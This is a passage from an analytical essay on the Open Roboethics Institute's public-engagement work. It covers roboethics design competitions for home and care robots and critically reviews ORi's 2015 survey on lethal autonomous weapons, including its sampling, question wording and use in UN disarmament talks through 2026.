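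The votes on the paired questions showed how many people changed their answers when the robot's owner changed, which the comments could not show. Someone who writes that people may do what they want with their property, for example, has not said what a hospital's robot should do. ORi also did not report how many comments expressed each attitude, although it had done so for the Tunnel Problem, so the comments cannot show which attitude was most common. The votes were therefore better for discovering that a detail affected people's answers, though the written reasons were a better source of designs.

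### The competition of 2021

The roboethics competitions asked people for designs instead of opinions. The organisers' paper, *Roboethics as a Design Challenge* (2022), describes the aims of turning ethical questions into an engineering task for anyone with basic programming skills and developing an evaluation method that reflected different stakeholders' values. The first competition took place online in August 2021 at RO-MAN, a conference on human-robot communication.

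Teams programmed a simulated TIAGo, a mobile robot with arms, to fetch things in a household of a single mother who works as a police officer, her teenage daughter, the daughter's college-aged boyfriend, a baby and a dog. The house contained alcohol, sharp objects, a credit card, the mother's work materials and her handgun. According to the *Challenge Overview* on the competition's website, the organisers supplied the code for recognising and picking up objects and left teams to decide which requests the robot should accept.

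Seven teams attempted the task, but only one, made up of four graduate students at the University of Toronto, sent in a full submission. Robohub's *RO-MAN Roboethics Competition* (2021) summarises their design, "Jeeves, the Ethically Designed Interface". The robot was to prevent harm, respect privacy and act as an extension of the mother, doing only what she would accept. The team turned these principles into five rules:

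- An item's owner can have the robot deliver it to anyone in the house, but nobody else can request it.
- The robot refuses any delivery that would create a hazard.
- The robot does not deliver alcohol when the mother is out.
- The person receiving an object must know how to use it without damaging it.
- The robot refuses if someone near the requester should not have the object.

Under these rules, the robot gives the boyfriend alcohol only if the mother requests it herself. It gives the baby no chocolate while the dog is in the room, because the dog cannot safely eat it. It delivers the mother's work documents only to her.

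Eleven judges, among them students, academics and people from industry, assessed the design on 8 August. Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* (2021) reports that they generally found it easy to understand and implement, but doubted that it would work in other situations. The robot would give the gun only to the mother, and Tae Wan Kim, a professor of business ethics, asked what would happen if an armed thief broke in and the daughter needed it to defend herself. Timothy Lee, an expert in mechatronics, asked what would happen if the mother was drunk and made the wrong decision. The judges also asked whether the robot should still defer to the mother alone if she had bought it with a long-term girlfriend.

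This was the ownership problem again, which the Toronto team had avoided by giving one person authority over the robot. That works only while that person is sober, well-meaning and the sole owner. Another of the judges' cases brought two of the team's rules into conflict. The mother gives her daughter jewellery for her birthday, and the daughter asks the robot for it while the baby and the dog are in the room and might choke on it. She may request the jewellery because she owns it, but the robot must not create a hazard. The team had made preventing harm its first priority, so presumably she has to wait.

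ORi also surveyed 172 people, mostly in the United States, about the design online through SurveyMonkey. About 43% thought it dealt effectively with the ethical challenges, around 40% were undecided, and about 18% thought it was neither effective nor relatable. About 60% disliked the assumption that the mother's intentions and choices are always good, which was the most useful result for a designer. Fewer wanted the robot to consider the daughter's or the boyfriend's perspective. More people seemed to value privacy than physical safety, the reverse of the team's priorities. ORi suggested that respondents may not have believed a home robot could hurt anyone, or that news about data breaches had made them worry about privacy.

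These opinions had no effect on the main prize, for which judges scored the designs with a rubric. The *Challenge Overview* lists C$1,000 for first place and a separate C$500 Citizen's Award, which ORi would fund and whose winner it would select. Robohub's *RO-MAN 2021 Roboethics Competition* (2021) had said the award would go to the team with the most votes in a public poll, but there was only one submission, so voters had nothing to choose between. The organisers did plan to include laypeople among the judges.

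The public was also asked too late to influence the design. Teams had to submit their reports, videos and code by 1 August, according to the competition's *Deliverables & Evaluation* page, but ORi did not invite the public to respond until 10 August, two days after the judges had met. ORi's account of the results a month later mentions no change to the design in response to either the public or the judges.

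### The competition of 2022 and a later challenge

The second competition, at the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) in Philadelphia in May 2022, received five submissions from Canada, Britain and the United States. According to the Open Roboethics Institute's *Second Roboethics Competition* (2022), teams first proposed a policy for what a home robot may fetch, and participants could then implement one of the proposals at a hackathon. One team used a database of risk ratings, and another trained its robot with rewards. A third had the robot listen for feedback after each task, which would at least let the people in the house correct it.

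ORi again ran a public survey, but only after the five proposals had been submitted. The answers could still have influenced the hackathon, though the hackathon report in Robohub's *#ICRA2022 Competitions* (2022) does not mention them.

One proposal, *Good Things Come in Trees* (Tuttösí, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), describes a robot that checks the user's age, emotional state and recent requests before it fetches anything. It usually refuses to give dangerous or mind-altering items to someone who is extremely angry. For 30 minutes after a request for a dangerous item, or for four hours after a request for a mind-altering one, it restricts what else it will bring. Such a robot could obey Emma "sometimes", depending on her mood and recent requests.

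The team chose these limits itself. It named the user, the developer and the company as its key stakeholders, leaving out anyone else in the house. It drew on research in psychology and robotics and on a professional code of ethics, but cited no survey of public opinion about robots, by ORi or anyone else.

An entry to the following year's challenge was closer to Emma's case. In *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023*, Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023) imagine Mohammed, a care-home resident with depression and respiratory problems, who asks a robot to help him relax and to fetch a bag that may contain cigarettes. Smoking is forbidden in the home. The robot first offers him chewing gum. When he insists on the bag, it infers that he wants to smoke, refuses with an explanation, and suggests meditation or a talk with a nurse. Unlike the robot that ORi's respondent had proposed, this one does not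 eventually give in.

Paster and colleagues acknowledge that the bag might contain only a phone. They also acknowledge that their design assumes Mohammed shares the robot's goal of keeping him healthy, when he might prefer to smoke if the choice were entirely his. To find out what such a robot should do, they suggest a video game in which one player is the resident and another is the robot, so that researchers could collect decisions from many people.

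## The 2015 survey on autonomous weapons

ORi's 2015 survey on autonomous weapons was supported by a legal argument. The law of war includes a provision called the Martens Clause, under which public opinion may help determine what is allowed. With cars and care robots, ORi had to hope that designers and regulators would take an interest in what people thought.

The clause first appeared in the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, and states later included it in the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions. It says that humane principles and "the dictates of the public conscience" still protect civilians and combatants in cases no treaty covers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate to uphold international humanitarian law, calls the clause a safety net because it stops states from assuming that they may do anything a treaty doesn't forbid. According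 to the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), some lawyers treat the clause as a binding test of whether a weapon is lawful, while others treat it as an ethical guideline.

The clause also does not explain how to find out what the public conscience dictates. Campaigns against earlier weapons appealed to the public conscience without relying on polls. The ICRC credits doctors, military veterans, religious figures and the testimony of victims with helping to secure the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call* (2018), a report arguing for a ban on autonomous weapons, counts polls as evidence of the public conscience but not as a sufficient measure of it. The wording of a question can influence the answers, and respondents may not have considered the moral issue. ORi claimed only that asking the public was one way to support what the clause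 requires.

### What ORi asked, and whom

ORi published the results on 9 November 2015 in *The Ethics and Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The survey compared two kinds of weapon. With a remotely operated weapons system (ROWS), such as the armed drones of the time, a person decides from a distance to use lethal force. A lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) makes that decision without human intervention. ORi repeated these definitions with every main question.

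Volunteers translated the questionnaire into 14 languages, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately, and helped to distribute it. In all, 1,002 people from 54 countries responded, though not all of them finished. Their average age was 34, and 11% of those who finished had served in the military. The six main questions, slightly shortened, had these results:

| Question | Most common answer | Number answering |
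|---|---|---|
| In a war, would you support your country using LAWS over ROWS? | No (71%) | 1,000 |
| Would you rather be attacked by LAWS than by ROWS? | No, by ROWS (60%) | 1,002 |
| If certain types of LAWS are to be banned, which should be? | All types (67%) | 957 |
| What is the main reason for supporting LAWS? | There are no valid reasons (32%) | 923 |
| What is the main reason for rejecting LAWS? | Humans should always make life-and-death decisions (34%) | 924 |
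| Should LAWS be developed or used? | No (56%) | 915 |

Dropouts cannot explain the majority on the last question, since about 512 people answered "no", more than half of the original 1,002. Recruitment is a bigger problem. Anyone with the link could take part, so the sample was again self-selected, and it was geographically lopsided. The United States (203), Canada (167), South Korea (100), Mexico (63) and the United Kingdom (50) supplied 583 of the respondents, and the other 49 countries averaged fewer than nine each. China and India, which together have more than a third of the world's population, supplied at most 50 each. The survey had no version in Hindi, Bengali or Japanese, although ORi described its translations as covering all major spoken languages.

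ORi nevertheless announced the results on Robohub under the headline *Global majority want autonomous weapons banned* (2015), and the article's first sentence made a similar claim about "the majority of people". Further down, ORi admitted that it had not collected a representative number of responses from all 54 countries, and said only that "our respondents" were reluctant to endorse the weapons. The survey therefore did not support the headline or the first sentence. Pooled figures can also hide large differences between countries. In a larger poll in 2017, Ipsos surveyed 11,500 people in 25 countries and found that 56% opposed the use of autonomous weapons. According to *Heed the Call*, however, 60% of the respondents in India were in favour.

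### The questions behind the headlines

The 67% for a ban came from a question that began by supposing some types of LAWS were going to be banned. Respondents then chose which types they felt most strongly about: air, sea, land, all of them or none. They could reject the premise by choosing "none", and 14% did. But someone undecided on whether to have a ban could reasonably accept the premise and answer "all". The question also allowed only one answer, so anyone who wanted to ban two of the three types had to choose one type or "all".

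ORi's summary also reported that 85% opposed using LAWS for offensive purposes. This figure combines three answers to the last question. 56% opposed both development and use, and another 29% thought that LAWS should be developed but never used, or developed and used only for defence. A further 10% accepted both offensive and defensive use, so ORi could also have reported that 39% accepted the development of autonomous weapons.

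On the first question, 71% said they would not support using lethal autonomous weapons over remotely operated ones. ORi presented this as a preference for remotely operated weapons, but a pacifist who wanted neither would have given the same answer.

ORi did not discuss a discrepancy between the answers to the ban question and the last question. About 640 people wanted a ban on the development and use of all types, but only about 512 later said that LAWS should not be developed or used. Even if everyone who dropped out in between had favoured the ban, at least 75 people must have called for a total ban and then given some other answer. Some may have accepted a ban only because the question presupposed one. Others may have wanted a treaty that binds every country, but defensive weapons for their own country if there is no treaty. Or the two questions about reasons, which came in between, may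 have changed their minds.

ORi included the reasons to see whether considering them affected people's opinions. To test this, it needed to ask the same question before and after presenting the reasons, or to omit them for a random half of the respondents. It did neither, so differences between the earlier and later answers could reflect either changed opinions or the different wording of the questions.

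### Reasons from an earlier survey

The lists of reasons came from a survey that Moon, Danielson and Van der Loos ran before ORi existed. Participants wrote their own reasons or voted for other people's. Two of the survey's nine questions were about the Predator, an American military drone. Moon, Danielson and Van der Loos (2011) report in *Survey-Based Discussions on Morally Contentious Applications of Interactive Robotics* that 35% of 300 participants thought remote-controlled Predators should carry lethal weapons in combat, 53% thought they should not, and 12% were neutral. The most popular reason for arming them, with 31% of the "yes" answers, was that a human operator still made the key decisions. Others pointed to the drone's effectiveness (22%) or the safety of soldiers (17%). Among opponents, 33% worried that distance would make operators feel less responsible for killing, and 22%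 said that killing is wrong.

The next question was about a Predator that would select its own targets. Moon and Millar later wrote that people who had supported the remote-controlled version for practical reasons rejected the autonomous one on principle, arguing that humans should always make life-and-death decisions. Respondents' reasoning may have changed less than this suggests. Someone who accepts the first drone because a human controls it and rejects the second because no human does is making the same argument both times. The order of the questions was also fixed, and the introduction to the first mentioned that the drone kept pilots out of danger, while the introduction to the second was neutral.

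The 2015 survey could not collect reasons in this way, because open answers would have arrived in every survey language and somebody would have had to translate and classify them all. ORi therefore offered a fixed list of reasons, which a volunteer could translate once. Of the respondents, 32% said that there was no valid reason to develop and use LAWS over ROWS, while only 5% said that there was no valid reason to reject LAWS.

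### What a question can bring with it

In 2016, Millar and Moon reviewed surveys of this kind in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Moon had led the design of ORi's survey and Millar had led the analysis, so they were partly reviewing their own work.

Millar and Moon mainly distinguish between asking about a technology and asking about one application of it. If a poll asks whether the government should use autonomous weapons to guard against terrorism, people can answer without knowing anything about autonomous weapons, because they already have a view on terrorism. To show this, Millar and Moon replace the weapons with "phased cyclotrons", and the question still seems answerable. They apply the point to a 2012 poll in which Americans approved of drone strikes on terrorist suspects abroad, which the *Washington Post* reported under the headline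 "The American Public Loves Drones". They suggest that the public loved eliminating terrorist suspects rather than drones.

A question can also provoke an emotion that affects people's moral judgment. In one experiment they cite, people who had watched a bully beat up a teenager wanted harsher punishment for an unrelated act of negligence than people who had watched abstract shapes. Mentioning terrorists or threatened soldiers might similarly raise support for the weapon in the poll. The third risk is language that makes a robot seem human. In a study by Kate Darling, people hesitated longer before crushing a small robot with a mallet if they had heard a story about its life in the lab. Calling a weapon a guard or protector might create similar sympathy.

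Millar and Moon do not show that these effects distorted any particular weapons poll, and they call for more research. In one survey they review, the political scientist Charli Carpenter tested the effect of wording by randomly giving some Americans a version with the terms "lethal robots" and "killer robots" and others a version with more neutral terms. The results did not differ.

Millar and Moon judge the first two questions of ORi's survey free of obvious traps, because the questions name no particular use for the weapons and come before any list of reasons. That is a little generous, since the first question asks respondents to imagine their own country at war. They are more critical of the questions about reasons, which mention value-laden matters such as soldiers' trauma and weapons falling into the wrong hands. They concede that these questions, which came before the general question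 on development and use, should ideally have come last. This concession applies to the 56% result but not to the 71%, 60% or 67%.

### Carpenter and Horowitz on context

ORi's survey appeared during a dispute about how much context a question should supply. In 2013, Carpenter had asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans how they felt about the trend towards completely autonomous weapons, and then asked them why. Fifty-five percent were opposed, as were 73% of active-duty military personnel.

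Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, thought it was a mistake to ask about autonomous weapons without giving any context, because people might picture the Terminator or might simply be against weapons. When he asked his own baseline question, 48% of respondents opposed the United States developing autonomous weapons and 38% approved. He then told some respondents that the weapons would protect American troops, or would do so more effectively than the alternatives, and support rose. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that public opposition put these weapons in breach of the Martens Clause.

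Carpenter replied in March 2016 on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. She objected that Horowitz had tested only conditions that favoured the weapons and none in which they malfunctioned or killed civilians. She also argued that he had measured the wrong thing. Conscience is supposed to restrain people when it conflicts with their self-interest, so a question that stresses a military benefit measures how many people will set their conscience aside. Carpenter thought the context should come from respondents' own explanations. In her survey, opponents tended to cite moral principles, while supporters mostly wanted to protect their own forces.

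A week later, Horowitz answered that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He had left out negative conditions because Carpenter had already found opposition without them, and he expected such conditions to increase that opposition. Most people know little about autonomous weapons, so a question without context measures a first reaction, which may change once governments and campaigners supply context in a public debate. Open-ended questions are also limited because people often cannot put their moral attitudes into words.

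The two agree that opinion changes when the question changes, but they disagree about whether opinion that changes so easily can count as conscience. Carpenter's distinction between morality and expedience is useful here, but hard to apply to the factor that seems to matter most, how often the weapon hits the wrong target.

*Algorithmic Aversion?* describes an experiment in which 999 Americans read about a UN-mandated operation against insurgents and chose between a remote-controlled and an autonomous drone, much the same choice as in ORi's first question. Most were initially averse to the autonomous drone, but support shifted rapidly towards it when they learned that it was even slightly less likely to misidentify its target. Telling them that a commander would take responsibility for any civilian deaths made no clear difference. ORi did not specify error rates, so some of the 71% in its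 survey may have assumed that the machine would make more mistakes. Someone who switches to the autonomous drone to spare civilians is also acting on a moral reason, as Carpenter's own account allows.

Much of this evidence is American, but an experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues, publicised by their institute in February 2026, covered the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries, although overall support was higher in China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state had no significant effect. This is some evidence against Millar and Moon's worry about the word "terrorist", but an aggressive state may anger people just as much.

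A wider survey in January 2026 asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, which varied in whether they were lethal and how autonomous they were. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) found in *Beyond Killer Robots* that fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. ORi's respondents were therefore not unusual in wanting a human to make the decision to kill. The 2026 respondents did not reject military AI in general, and the best predictor of their support for it was whether they thought AI was beneficial. Unexpectedly, people who saw more risks in AI were also more supportive, perhaps because they thought it would be dangerous for their country to fall behind.

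### From the survey to the United Nations

Four days after ORi released its results, Moon presented them in Geneva to states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. At their annual meeting, the states had to decide whether and how to continue discussing LAWS. Robohub's *Open Roboethics initiative delivers statement to United Nations CCW* (2015) reproduces the speech of 13 November. Moon cited the figures of 71%, 67% and 85%, and pointed to the Martens Clause as a reason for delegates to take an interest. Moon also cautioned that nobody agrees on what "public conscience" means, and that it would be wrong to treat a single survey as an accurate measure of it.

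Moon told delegates that the survey had over 1,000 responses from 54 countries and that data from non-English-speaking countries remained scarce, but did not mention that the respondents were volunteers or that more than half came from five countries. Moon then concluded that "the public" was reluctant to endorse LAWS, and also said that 67% wanted all types banned, without explaining that the question had presupposed a ban.

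The meeting agreed only to hold another informal meeting of experts in April 2016, as it had done the year before. Nothing suggests that the survey affected this decision.

Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, cited the survey in *Heed the Call* alongside Carpenter's survey and the 2017 Ipsos poll, though it called ORi the "Open Robotics Initiative". It used the 56% figure rather than the higher 67%, which was the more careful choice. But it wrote that 34% of respondents rejected the weapons because humans should always make life-and-death decisions. ORi had asked all respondents, including those who supported LAWS, for the main reason to reject them, so the 34% doesn't measure how many people opposed the weapons for that reason.

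The campaign also commissioned its own polls. Ipsos ran one in late 2020 and early 2021 with 20,505 adults in 28 countries. An average of 61% opposed the use of LAWS and 21% supported it, according to *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021). Human Rights Watch presented the result as a message to political leaders in *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021). Campaigners had little need for ORi's polls when polls of this size were available.

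The survey's role in official discussions is harder to establish. The ICRC invited Moon to a meeting of experts on the ethics of autonomous weapons in August 2017, and in its report on the subject it described polls as "a potential marker of the public conscience". No government is known to have cited the survey, but a citation in one of the many national statements could easily have gone unnoticed.

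The talks have moved slowly. In 2016 the treaty's members set up a formal group of governmental experts. Five years later they still could not agree to negotiate a new treaty, and Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate 'killer robots'* (2021) reported that they would only continue discussions. Supporters of new rules also turned to the UN General Assembly. Its disarmament committee approved a first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023, according to The Ploughshares Monitor's *A first-ever resolution on autonomous weapons* (2023). A year later, the Assembly called for informal talks in New York in 2025, as Klare (2024) describes in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*.

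The expert group in Geneva finished three years of work in September 2026 with a report that Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called significantly watered down. On 21 November the treaty's members pledged only to hold further talks, aimed at developing new rules within two years, and left open whether these would be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

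The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. A worldwide majority in a poll, however well sampled, therefore has little effect unless it sways the governments most attached to these weapons. Advocacy groups blamed Russia above all for the weak outcome in November. In the 2017 Ipsos poll, opposition to autonomous weapons was highest in Russia, at 69%.
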